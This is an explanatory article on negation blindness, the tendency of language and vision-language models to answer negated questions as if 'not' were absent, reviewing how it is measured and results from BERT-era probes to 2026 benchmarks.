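# Negation blindness in language and vision-language models

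## What negation blindness is and how it is measured

Negation blindness is the tendency of an AI model to respond to a sentence containing "not", "no" or "without" as if that word were missing. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) open *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* with the example of a language model that answers "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" Models also make this mistake when generating images. When Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2024), in *Negation Blindness in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, Gemini and Copilot in English for an image of a market with no car, each failed in at least two of five attempts.

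The model usually has the relevant fact. It also answers "Madrid" to the plain question, where that answer is correct. Ordinary factual questions therefore don't reveal the problem, and teaching the model more facts might not fix it.

### The models

A language model computes how probable each possible token (a word, part of a word, or punctuation mark) is, given the text around it. It gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 6 higher is about 400 times as probable.

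Some language models, called masked models, fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence using the words on both sides of it. The best known is BERT, which Google released in October 2018. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don’t Know What Stuff Isn’t* (2023) describes it as the company's first language model to teach itself from a massive volume of online data. Left-to-right models, such as GPT, Llama and Claude, predict the next token from only the text before it, and write by repeating this step. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions.

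An image-text encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, turns a picture and a caption into lists of numbers (vectors) and scores the match by how similar the two vectors are. A search engine can use it to return the pictures closest to a query. With negation blindness, a search for "a street with no cars" returns streets full of cars. A multimodal chat model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and, unlike an encoder, replies in words, so a user can ask it what is missing from a photograph.

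Research on vision-language models uses a related term, "affirmation bias", which *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines as a systematic tendency to select a caption of the kind "X is present" even when the correct description is "no X". It differs slightly from negation blindness because it concerns which caption a model selects for a picture and needs no second, un-negated question for comparison.

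### An exact definition

Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, describe a model as negation-blind only when it answers the positive question adequately and then gives the same answer to the negated question. In their opening example, they gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, a passage about Jimi Hendrix and asked who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967, then who did not. The model replied "Jimi Hendrix" both times.

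Paired prompts differ only in the negation, and the original answer is the answer to the prompt without it. Much of the earlier research scored only negated questions. Kim and colleagues object that a wrong answer to a negated question can come from either mishandling the negation or having the underlying fact wrong. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that Barcelona is the capital of Spain may answer "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" even though it handled "not" correctly. Telling the two cases apart requires the original answer.

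Misreading the scope of a negation, meaning the part of the sentence that the negation word denies, is also different from negation blindness. "The minister did not resign because of the scandal" can mean that she stayed in office, or that she resigned for some other reason. A model that picks the unintended reading has applied "not" to the wrong part of the sentence, while a negation-blind model doesn't respond to the word at all.

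Guessing is easier to distinguish from negation blindness, at least with enough questions. A guessing model's errors are spread across all the wrong answers, whereas a negation-blind model errs by choosing the original answer every time. When there are several options, this can put the blind model's score well below chance.

### Where the name comes from

The failure existed before the term "negation blindness". Nadeem and colleagues used that term and "the NO Syndrome" in a paper posted on 27 August 2024. They wrote five prompts for images: a person or dog with no spectacles, an elephant with no tusks, flowers with no blue, a market with no car, and a car with no dog on top. They ran each prompt five times each in English, Hindi and French. Across the three languages, GPT-4 got 72% of its images wrong and Copilot 83%. Gemini produced images only for the English prompts and got 60% wrong.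 The elephant prompt had by far the most failures, 34 in 35 attempts.

The study is small, with 25 images per model and language, and it mixes two kinds of failure. Elephants normally have tusks, so a generator that ignored the words "with no tusks" would draw them anyway. But cars don't normally carry dogs, so when a dog appears on the roof, the prompt's mention of a dog must have put it there. This second kind of failure is more telling, and it occurred in two of GPT-4's five English attempts, three of Gemini's and four of Copilot's. The models almost always drew a room with no furniture and a mosque with no worshippers correctly.

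The evidence in Nadeem and colleagues' paper points at least as much to the image generators as to the large language models named in its title. GPT-4 presented one picture of a tusked elephant with the sentence "Here is the image of an elephant without tusks". Nadeem and colleagues point out that the systems produced text and images by essentially separate processes, with no check of one against the other. When the researchers asked for text with an exclusion, such as a description of the Earth that didn't use the word, they could not provoke a single violation.

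Those generators still have the problem. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, a 2026 benchmark paper, shows that FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 produce nearly the same picture with and without the negation, for example an open pitcher plant for "unopened pitcher plant". The paper distinguishes a negated prompt, which is an ordinary instruction containing a negation, from a "negative prompt", which is a separate input field in many image programs for things to keep out of the picture.

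The name spread from images to text. In *Negation*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) apply both labels to language models in general. Later that year, Kim and colleagues presented "negation blindness" as their own term and gave it the definition above.

### The measures

The simplest measure is accuracy on negated prompts, the share that the model answers correctly. It can't distinguish errors caused by negation blindness from errors caused by missing knowledge.

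Yoon and colleagues therefore measure in sequence. They first check the original answer against the source's answer key and set aside every pair in which it is wrong. On the rest they compute the answer change rate:

answer change rate = (pairs with a right original answer and a different answer under negation) ÷ (pairs with a right original answer)

Suppose a model receives 100 pairs, each made up of a question and the same question with "not" added. It answers 80 of the original questions correctly, and in 50 of those 80 pairs its answer changes when "not" is added. The answer change rate is 50/80, or 62.5%. In the other 30 pairs the model gives the same answer to both questions, which shows negation blindness. The 20 pairs with a wrong original answer don't count.

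A changed answer can still be useless. "Banana" is not the capital of Spain, but a model that says so hasn't understood the question. Hence a further measure:

category preservation rate = (changed answers of the same kind as the original answer) ÷ (changed answers)

If 45 of the 50 changed answers in the invented example name another city, the rate is 90%. By design, any answer of the right type (here, a city) counts, whether or not it is true.

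Both rates depend on judging whether two answers mean the same thing. Yoon and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for this and compared its verdicts with the majority view of three of the authors. The two agreed in 98% of cases on repetition, which is good, and in about 85% on category, which is passable. GPT-5.6 Luna was also one of the eight models tested, so it graded its own answers as well.

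Kim and colleagues count the same repetitions but divide by something else. Their BLD score ("BLD" for blindness) is

BLD = |V₊ ∩ V₋| ÷ |Q|

where Q is the set of all questions, V₊ the set in which the model gives the correct original answer to the positive version, and V₋ the set in which it gives that same answer to the negated version. Lower is better. For the invented model the score is 30/100, or 30%, although it repeated itself in 37.5% of the pairs where it could have. The denominator has an awkward consequence: every fact a model lacks improves its score. A model that got all the original questions wrong would have a perfect BLD of zero.

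All of these look only at the final answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, look at the logits underneath. Their prompts have the form "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and each comes with two candidate words: y₊, which correctly completes the original prompt ("frog"), and y₋, which correctly completes the negated one ("mammal"). For any prompt P, call the logit difference

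g(P) = logit of y₋ − logit of y₊

The model is right on the original prompt if g is below zero, and right on the negated prompt if g is above zero. Accuracy on negated prompts is the share of pairs in which the model is right on the negated prompt. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which g is larger for the negated prompt than for the original, meaning that adding "not" moved the preference in the right direction by any amount.

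A second invented example shows how a model can be sensitive to negation and still answer wrongly. On the original prompt, the gap for the right negated answer is −6, which makes "frog" about 400 times as probable as "mammal". Adding "not" has a large effect, raising the gap to −1, but "frog" is still 2.7 times as probable, so a model that picks the more probable word will output "frog". Zhou and colleagues often found this combination of sensitivity and error in the open models they tested.

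So a model that looks blind to negation from its answers may still be sensitive to it internally. But sensitivity can overstate how well a model handles negation, because it counts a shift from −6 to −5.9 the same as one from −6 to +3. If negation changed the logits at random, about half the pairs would still move the right way, so a sensitivity of 60% would be little better than chance. Measuring sensitivity also requires access to the logits, which many commercial services don't provide.

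### Four tasks for the same question

Kim and colleagues built their tests around the idea that a question's format may matter as much as its content. They sort tasks by complexity, which is how much the model has to take into account, and constrainedness, which is how narrowly the task limits the possible replies. For example, choosing from given options is more constrained than writing freely.

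The four tasks differ in complexity and in how tightly they constrain the answer. The boolean task is simple and tightly constrained. The model answers yes or no to questions such as "Is Beijing the capital of China?" and "Is {not Beijing} the capital of China?", where the braces stand for anything other than Beijing. The awkward wording is deliberate, because any competent speaker would answer "Yes" to "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?" The multiple-choice task is equally constrained but more complex, because the model sees the correct answer to the original question alongside other names from the same passage. In the cloze task, the model fills a gap in a statement, such as "___ is not the capital of China". The free-form task asks a question without options, such as "What is not the capital of China?" It is the least constrained of the four and more complex than the cloze task.

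The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia with web passages that contain the answers. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini helped construct the data, including the negated versions, and three people checked the set. The tested models, from 2023 and 2024, were ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 version), LLaMA3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first number in the table is the BLD score, as a percentage. The number in brackets is the percentage of correct original answers that the model repeated under negation, which is BLD divided by accuracy on the original questions.

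| Model | Boolean | Multiple choice | Cloze | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30.9 (40.7) | 36.0 (38.0) | 49.2 (57.0) | 43.0 (48.1) |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 38.5 (45.5) | 67.7 (71.1) | 49.2 (56.6) | 34.3 (39.0) |
| Mistral-7B | 31.7 (34.9) | 67.1 (70.1) | 42.7 (50.7) | 27.8 (32.5) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.7 (55.1) | 34.0 (35.1) | 53.4 (59.6) | 26.1 (30.8) |

Kim and colleagues conclude from the boolean column that ChatGPT is the least blind of the four models, even though Mistral is more accurate. The numbers in brackets reverse the order. ChatGPT answered only 76% of the original boolean questions correctly, against Mistral's 91%, so it had fewer chances to repeat a right answer. They are right that low accuracy on negated questions isn't the same as blindness, but this comparison doesn't support that point. The difference is also small. The published percentages fit a set of 356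 questions per task, which would make ChatGPT's lead in BLD three questions.

The multiple-choice column is the strongest evidence that the models are not guessing at random. Each negated question has four options, and any option except the original answer counts as correct, so random guessing would score 75%. LLaMA3.1 scored 31%, Mistral 33%, ChatGPT 63% and Claude 65%, all below chance.

No model is best or worst in every task format. Claude has the highest BLD score in the boolean and cloze tasks and the lowest in the other two. A single score for a model's negation blindness therefore means little unless the task format is given with it.

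The score rose with the popularity of the answer, measured by its Wikipedia page views, and for LLaMA3.1 the widest gap between popularity groups was about 31 points. Kim and colleagues suspect a shortcut, in which the model gives the original answer despite the negation because it has seen the fact so often in positive form. The score fell with model size, and in multiple choice the LLaMA3.1 model with 405 billion parameters scored 37 points lower than the one with 8 billion. However, one row of their supplementary results on size can't be right. It lists LLaMA3.2-1B with 65.7% accuracy on negated questions and a BLD of 46.1%. These add up to more than 100%, which is impossible because no reply can both repeat the original answer and count as correct under negation.

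Prompting the models to reason in steps before answering improved the average score of all four, with Claude's falling from 40.8 to 29.0, but ChatGPT got worse on the boolean task. The largest gain for a single model came from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, which lowered its free-form score from 46.9 to 17.4.

### What can spoil a test

People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" A person might take "not" for a slip of the tongue and helpfully answer "Madrid", and a model trained on human text could do something similar. The test would then measure tolerance for mistakes in the prompt. Yoon and colleagues told their automatic checker to accept odd questions as long as they were grammatical, so this objection applies fully to their benchmark. Kim and colleagues have a partial reply. Their retrained Qwen model wrote reasoning such as "But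 wait, the question is asking which player was NOT sent off", which they take as evidence that models don't treat "not" as a typing error. However, this is evidence only about the retrained model, and it doesn't show how the ordinary version interpreted "not" before answering. Requests that naturally exclude something, such as a recipe without nuts, avoid the problem.

A negated question can also have too many correct answers to list in an answer key. Every city but Madrid, for example, is a correct answer to the Spanish question. Testers instead check that the answer changed or compare two chosen words, as Zhou and colleagues do. These measures can fail when the original question also has several right answers. Suppose a model answers "Matthew" to "Who wrote one of the four Gospels?" and "Luke" to "Who did not write one of the four Gospels?" The second answer is wrong, but it passes both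 measures because it differs from the first and is of the right kind. Yoon and colleagues guard against this in one of their six sources, a set of questions about invented families, by keeping only questions with exactly one answer.

The choice of negation word can also change the question. "What is never the capital of India?" may be a question about all of history. Calcutta is not the capital now, but it was the capital of British India until 1911, so it fits "not" and arguably fails "never". Yoon and colleagues built 126,756 pairs with *not*, *n't*, *never* and *by no means* and discarded 17% of them, nearly always because the negation no longer denied the whole of the original statement. Of the pairs discarded for that reason, 84% used "never". People find this hard to judge too, and the three authors who checked a sample agreed unanimously on how much the negation covered in only 77%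 of cases. In an extra experiment, Kim and colleagues included words like "hardly" and "seldom". "Who hardly smokes the hookah in *Alice in Wonderland*?" is not the negation of "Who smokes the hookah?", so giving the same answer to both is weak evidence of negation blindness.

Vrabcová and colleagues give a model a premise and a hypothesis and ask it to answer True or False to whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Each hypothesis is paired with a version whose main verb is negated, and exactly one of the two follows. They removed all neutral items, where the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, because negation doesn't affect those in a uniform way. A model that ignores "not" but judges every plain hypothesis correctly gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets one right and one wrong and scores 50% overall. Random guessing and always answering True also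 give 50%, so overall accuracy can't distinguish the three. Separate scores for plain and negated items show the difference between the model that ignores "not", which scores 100% and 0%, and one that guesses at random, which scores 50% on both. Identifying a model that always answers True also requires checking how often it gives each answer.

The same paper suggests that forcing models to reply True or False may also have raised their scores, compared with earlier work in which models had to keep to the answer format unaided. A badly formatted reply is an error, but it doesn't show that the model mishandled negation.

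Randomness is a last source of error. Many chat systems pick each token by a weighted random draw, and Kim and colleagues ran their tests with a setting that leaves the output fairly random. A model may then answer the negated question differently only because its answers vary between runs. Yoon and colleagues had their open models always take the most probable token, which removes the problem. Where that isn't possible, running the original prompt twice would show how often the answer changes without negation.

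## Negated factual questions, from BERT to the models of 2026

By 2019, about a year after Google released BERT, researchers were testing how language models handle "not" in factual statements. They gave a model a statement with one word missing and compared its guesses for that word with and without the negation.

### A robin is not a bird

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, adapted her test from brain research. About 400 milliseconds after a person reads a word, electrodes on the scalp record a response called the N400, whose size depends on how well the word fits what came before. According to Ettinger, Ira Fischler and colleagues found in 1983 that, by this measure, people expect "bird" after "A robin is a" and also after "A robin is not a", where it makes the sentence false. She tested whether BERT was similarly insensitive to negation.

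Ettinger's 72 test sentences use Fischler's 18 nouns and nine categories. Each noun appears in four sentences, with a right or a wrong category and with or without "not", as in "A robin is a bird", "A robin is not a bird", "A robin is a tree" and "A robin is not a tree". Ettinger hid the last word and compared the probabilities BERT gave to the two endings. She left a full stop after the gap so that BERT would be more likely to predict a single word than the start of a phrase.

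She tested two sizes of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both gave the true ending the higher probability in every plain sentence and in none of the negated ones. For every plain sentence, the right category was among each model's five most probable words, so both had the relevant facts. For "A robin is not a", the larger model's top five words were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

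Guessing would have gotten about half the negated sentences right, so a score of zero needs another explanation. But that score comes from only 18 negated sentences with a single pattern, and Ettinger warns against drawing strong conclusions from such small sets. The choice of endings also puts BERT at a disadvantage. People rarely have reason to write that a robin is not a tree, so training a model to predict what people write does little to make "tree" probable, whatever the model has learned about "not".

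### Forty thousand negated facts

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a similar test on 42,867 negated statements. They took LAMA, an existing collection of fill-in-the-blank statements built mostly from databases of facts, and inserted a negation into each template by hand. For example, "X was born in ___" became "X was not born in ___", which yielded one negated statement for each person in the database. They tested the two sizes of BERT and other language models from the same period, Transformer-XL and two versions of ELMo.

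Kassner and Schütze compared the predictions for each pair in two ways. Overlap is the share of pairs in which the most probable word is the same with and without the negation. Rank correlation compares the order of the candidate words, from most to least probable, under the two prompts. It is 100 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Because a word that correctly completes a statement should not also complete its denial, they treat high values on either measure as a failure to understand negation.

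The table gives the overlap for six of their eight groups of facts, with the rank correlation in brackets.

| Facts | Number | BERT-large | ELMo (larger version) | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, many subjects share an answer | 20,006 | 45.0 (84.8) | 89.4 (96.3) | 46.6 (90.6) |
| Wikidata, many-to-many | 13,096 | 54.2 (88.9) | 80.5 (96.2) | 44.2 (92.4) |
| Wikidata, one-to-one | 937 | 22.7 (47.2) | 56.5 (93.0) | 88.7 (89.7) |
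| Common sense | 2,996 | 31.3 (88.6) | 53.5 (96.2) | 32.0 (91.1) |
| Reading-test questions | 305 | 41.9 (86.5) | 53.1 (96.4) | 46.9 (91.8) |
| Dates of birth | 1,825 | 0.3 (56.8) | 7.5 (90.7) | 21.9 (87.8) |

BERT-large changed its top word in roughly half the cases or more, but in most groups the order of its candidates barely changed. Low overlap also doesn't always show that the model handled negation well. For dates of birth, it is close to zero because texts rarely mention when somebody was not born, and BERT's completions were often nonsense. Some changes were sensible. After "The capital of X is not", the most probable words were "listed", "known" and "mentioned", which is how such sentences usually continue.

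A reviewer objected that the rank correlation might be high for any two similar prompts. Kassner and Schütze checked this by comparing BERT's predictions for pairs of affirmative statements about different subjects, such as "Einstein born in ___" and "Newton born in ___". In six of the eight groups, the predictions for these pairs correlated significantly less than those for a statement and its negation, so changing the subject affected BERT's predictions more than adding "not" did.

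In some of their examples, negation made the original answer more probable. BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of about 61% as the completion of "Birds can ___" and about 74% for "Birds cannot ___". Adding "not" to "Platonism is named after ___" raised the probability of "Plato" from about 22% to 79%, which is harder to excuse because people do write that certain birds cannot fly. BERT also got some right, completing "Lexus is owned by ___" with "Toyota" and the negated version with "Ferrari".

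Unlike the answer change rate, overlap counts every pair, including those where the original answer was wrong. The overlap figures therefore reflect both negation blindness and gaps in factual knowledge.

Kassner and Schütze suspected that one cause was the rarity of negated sentences in training text. They trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences describing 200 subjects. The subjects fell into groups with shared properties, so that a member of a "good" group was also "not bad". The corpus included both kinds of sentence for 70% of the subjects and only one kind for the rest, and the test was to complete the missing sentences. The model scored 90% on the training sentences and 20% on the missing ones.

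So balancing the corpus was not enough. But BERT did just as badly on missing positive sentences as on missing negative ones, so its difficulty was in inferring either form from the other and was not specific to "not". When Kassner and Schütze fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences in this artificial language as true or false, it classified every unseen sentence correctly.

### Natural sentences and richer context

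The sentences in these tests are unnatural, and Ettinger already had evidence that this matters. She added a second set, from a 2008 study by Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg, in which half are sentences somebody might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", with "easy" and "difficult" as the endings. The other half are less natural, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ___", with "good" and "bad".

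On the natural negated sentences, the larger BERT model always gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one, and the smaller model did so 87.5% of the time. Both again scored zero on the less natural negated sentences. The percentages fit eight sentences per condition, which would mean the smaller model made one mistake on the natural ones.

This small change in wording makes a large difference, but Ettinger doubts that naturalness itself explains it. She thinks a more likely explanation is that natural statements appear more often in the training data. A model trained on many examples of "quitting isn't easy" can complete the sentence from memory without processing the negation. The larger model's other predictions support this explanation. Its five most probable endings for both "A fast food dinner on a first date is very ___" and "A fast food dinner on a first date isn't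 very ___" include "good", "nice" and "romantic".

*Context Matters* (Gubelmann and Handschuh, 2022) drew on linguistics to take a pragmatic view of negation, which starts from how people use it in context. Earlier research on language models had almost exclusively treated negation semantically, as a matter of what makes a sentence true. Gubelmann and Handschuh describe their results as "much more optimistic".

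The test pairs a context sentence with a second sentence that contains a blank. Whether a particular word can fill the blank depends on whether a verb is negated. In an invented example of the same type, "bread" fits "Anna bought bread. What Anna bought was ___" but contradicts "Anna did not buy bread. What Anna bought was ___". The prompt contains everything the model needs, so missing knowledge can't cause the error.

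A repetition of the experiment only partly supported this optimism. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, found flaws in the original test that weaken its conclusions. They built a stricter version in which the two prompts in each pair differ only in whether a verb is negated. They ran it on the smaller and larger versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer. Only the larger RoBERTa behaved broadly as it should, and the smaller BERT was mostly insensitive to negation.

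The larger BERT had looked reasonably sensitive to negation in the original experiment and passed the basic test of *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, but it failed the control tests completely, so its apparent success may have come from something other than the negation. In all four models, the word that the context ruled out was still the most probable one in a significant number of cases. *The Self-Contained Italian Negation Test (SCIN)*, by Gullace, Kletz and colleagues, applied the same type of test to Italian versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which did not adjust their predictions to the negation either.

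Context therefore helps at least one masked model, but that model still often predicts the forbidden word. Zhou and colleagues later found the same combination of sensitivity and error in larger, left-to-right models.

### Repeating a word from the prompt

A negated sentence usually has to mention what it denies, and the mention alone can mislead a language model. In their second experiment, Kassner and Schütze put a wrong word and a question mark in front of a plain statement. When "Birds can ___" became "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT-large changed its answer from "fly" to "talk".

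This test used only statements that BERT-large had completed correctly. When the extra word was a wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly, BERT lost 30% to 100% of its correct answers, depending on the group of facts. A random word caused much smaller losses in most groups. Putting 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know." between the extra word and the statement reduced the losses by less than 20 percentage points in every group.

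Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, found the same attraction in left-to-right models. For the factual part of their study they used 3,360 negated statements with the end missing, such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___", each with a list of wrong completions (here "NSAID", "painkiller", "drug" and "medicine"). They scored the models by weighted hit rate:

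weighted hit rate = (total probability of the wrong words among the top k predictions) ÷ (total probability of the top k predictions)

In an invented example, a model's three most probable words are "drug" at 20%, "food" at 15% and "medicine" at 5%. "Drug" and "medicine" are on the list of wrong answers, so the hit rate is (20 + 5)/40, or 62.5%. If k is 1, the score for a single statement is either 0 or 100%, and the average is the share of statements whose most probable completion is wrong.

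Given only the negated statement, every size of GPT-Neo, a family of open models, had a hit rate below 15%, although the rate grew with size. The comparison with BERT, whose results look much worse, favors GPT-Neo because a left-to-right model can continue "isn't a kind of" with almost anything, and any word missing from the list counts as harmless. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list is a weakness. A hit rate for the same statements without the negation would show how much of the low score is due to "isn't".

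When they put the true statement first in the prompt ("An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of ___"), the hit rate rose drastically. The models tended to repeat "medicine", although the contrast could have helped them notice the negation. Joining the two sentences with "Therefore" brought no improvement and made the largest model worse. The prompt may be partly at fault, since the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

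The models might repeat "medicine" because they strongly associate it with "expectorant". To check this, Truong and colleagues replaced the subject with a meaningless placeholder in both sentences. The hit rate rose further, especially for the single most probable word. They conclude that the models were mainly copying from the preceding text and relied less on the association with the subject.

The study also covered GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and InstructGPT, the version of it that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions. Truong and colleagues conclude that the models they examined are insensitive to the presence of negation. Only instruction-tuned models scored above chance on the study's reasoning tasks.

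### Eight models in 2026

Yoon and colleagues updated this kind of test with current models and much more varied questions. After discarding the faulty pairs, they had 105,048 left from six existing benchmarks.

| Source | What the model receives | Example without negation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | a question | What is the capital of India? | 37,426 |
| RippleEdits | an unfinished statement | The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is ___ | 14,150 |
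| PhantomWiki | a question about an invented world, with documents | Who is the father-in-law of Vita Herrera? | 5,668 |
| SynthWorlds | a question with invented names, with documents | Who influenced the field of work of Vail Thorne? | 840 |
| GQA | a question and an image | What is the color of the clean shirt? | 15,912 |
| PTR | a question and an image | What is the color of the sleep area of the bed? | 31,052 |

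Each question can appear with up to four negations. The scores below come from the half of the pairs that Yoon and colleagues set aside for testing.

The scores are answer change rates in percent, so higher is better. The "Text only" column is the plain average of the first four sources. It allows a fair comparison with Llama and OLMo, which Yoon and colleagues averaged over four sources instead of six because these models can't process images. The last column instead shows the percentage of original questions the model answered correctly.

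| Model | PopQA | RippleEdits | PhantomWiki | SynthWorlds | GQA | PTR | Average | Text only | Originals correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 40.8 | 14.1 | 66.4 | 35.0 | 46.3 | 31.8 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 32.6 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 58.1 | 31.1 | 50.4 | 42.3 | 58.3 | 44.4 | 47.4 | 45.5 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 68.2 | 44.8 | 70.1 | 42.9 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 62.6 | 56.5 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.4 | 52.5 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 55.2 | 66.2 | 52.9 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
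| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.3 | 13.5 | 26.8 | 32.2 | – | – | 28.9 | 28.9 | 39.3 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 56.2 | 32.0 | 65.3 | 30.5 | – | – | 46.0 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3 | 43.6 | 39.1 | 31.6 | 61.4 | 57.1 | 48.0 | 42.4 | 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.3 | 51.0 | 67.0 | 34.9 | 73.7 | 68.6 | 60.3 | 54.8 | 54.3 |

Every model repeated a correct original answer in more than a third of cases on average, and Llama did so in 71%. The two closed models had no clear advantage over the open ones. Claude Sonnet 5 came second to Gemma 3-27B, an open model, and GPT-5.6 Luna did worse on text alone than OLMo, which has only 7 billion parameters.

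When the models did change their answer, the new one was usually of the right type, with category preservation rates between 87.2% for Llama and 97.8% for Gemma 3-27B. They did not produce nonsense like BERT's about dates of birth. Their remaining error was repeating the original answer.

The averages hide large differences between sources. Llama changed its answer in only 13.5% of the unfinished statements from RippleEdits but in 43.3% of the PopQA questions, although both test ordinary facts. The format may be part of the reason. In "What is not the capital of India?" the negation comes near the start, whereas in "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ___" the model has to produce the answer right after "not". But Qwen3.5-9B did about equally well on both, so format can't be the whole explanation.

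The ranking of models is most surprising on PhantomWiki. Its questions are about invented people, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Gemma 3-4B, the smallest model in the comparison, changed 66.4% of its answers there, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 5, while GPT-5.6 Luna changed only 39.1%. Models evidently repeat their answers even when the questions aren't about famous facts they have seen thousands of times.

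### Confident answers and favourite answers

Yoon and colleagues found that the more confident the six open models were in their original answers, the more often they repeated them when the question was negated. They measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer. Kim and colleagues' finding that popular answers produce more negation blindness is consistent with this.

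The strength and shape of the relation differ from model to model. It could also partly reflect question type, since the percentages pool very different sources. If colour questions produce both confident answers and frequent repetition for unrelated reasons, the two will correlate in the pooled data. Still, the relation fits the arithmetic of logits. The further ahead the original answer is, the more "not" must shift the logits for another answer to overtake it.

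The models also gave certain answers especially often under negation. For example, a model might tend to answer "Paris" when asked which city is not the capital of a given country, which is correct for Spain but wrong for France. For each type of question, Yoon and colleagues identified the model's most frequent answer under negation, then compared cases where it was also the original answer with cases where it was not. For Gemma 3-12B, the answer change rate was 34.2% in the first group and 53.2% in the second. The rate was lower in the first group for 42 of the 44 combinations of model and source.

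The method itself produces some of this gap, because Yoon and colleagues identified the favourite from the same test answers they scored, including the repetitions. If a model often repeats "white" when asked what is not the colour of a white shirt, the repetitions can by themselves make "white" its most frequent negated answer. The white shirts then fall into the first group and lower that group's rate. Choosing the favourite on one half of the questions and measuring the rates on the other half would reduce the problem, though an answer that a model is generally prone to repeat would still tend to come out as the favourite. However, Yoon and colleagues have separate evidence from the model's internal computation that negation pushes it towards particular answers.

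### How far to trust the 2026 figures

The answer change rate uses only pairs with a correct original answer, and on average the models got 32% to 54% of the original questions right, with Gemma 3-12B getting 22% on PopQA. The rate therefore describes, as intended, what models do with facts they can recall, but each model is tested on a different set of questions. A stronger model also gets obscure questions right, and if it is less confident in those answers, it will change them more readily when the question is negated. This would favour Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna over the small models. Comparing the models only on questions that all of them answered correctly would show whether it does.

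The averages also give every source the same weight. SynthWorlds, with 840 pairs, counts as much as PopQA, with 37,426, and only a few hundred of the SynthWorlds pairs can remain after the split and the removal of wrong originals. SynthWorlds has the lowest rate for four of the six models tested on all six sources, including both closed models. Without it, Claude Sonnet 5's average would rise from 60% to 65% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 48% to 51%. The ranking would stay much the same, and repetition would still be common.

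GPT-5.6 Luna both graded the answers and decided which negated questions were sound. The grading is less worrying, because deciding whether two short answers mean the same thing leaves little room for favouritism. However, all the answers that people checked came from Gemma 3-12B, so nobody has tested whether the judge is as accurate when grading its own answers. The check on answer category also covered only 39 answers, and the judge and the human majority never rejected the same one.

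Agreement on the selection of questions was weaker. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.44 among the three human annotators and 0.33 between their majority and the judge. Yoon and colleagues say this is partly because nearly every question passed. Chance agreement is then high, and a few disputed cases lower kappa sharply.

The disputes over "never" matter little for the repetition rate, because "never" excludes everything that "not" excludes and more. New Delhi is the capital of India, so a model that repeats it is wrong whether the question is "What is not the capital of India?" or "What is never the capital of India?" The disputes are about which other answers are acceptable, and the answer change rate doesn't depend on that.

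Two omissions are more serious. First, Yoon and colleagues do not report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned in steps before they answered. When Kim and colleagues prompted older models to do so, the average blindness score of all four fell. If the closed models answered immediately, the table may understate how well they do when they reason first. Second, Yoon and colleagues did not test more capable systems, and the rates for these two models, which they describe as "production-class", can't show how such systems would perform.

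Yoon and colleagues also did not put the questions to people. The three annotators only judged questions and answers. Without knowing how often people would repeat an answer, we cannot tell how many of the repeated answers are due to the odd wording and how many to a failure to process "not".

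## How model size changes the failure

Language models usually get better at a task as they get larger and train on more text. But in several studies from 2022 and 2023, larger models did worse than smaller ones on negated questions, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Sometimes the scores recovered at still larger sizes, which made the curve U-shaped. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) lists a similar decline for "few", with larger left-to-right models more likely to continue a phrase such as "Few robins are" with "birds".

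### Why a larger model can do worse

Larger models can score lower on negated questions if they get better at the original question, the one without "not", before they learn to register the negation. For example, a model might have to complete "A beagle is not a type of ___" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Let p be the chance that the model answers the original question correctly and q the chance that it registers the negation. We assume that the model switches to the other option if it registers "not" and otherwise keeps its original answer.

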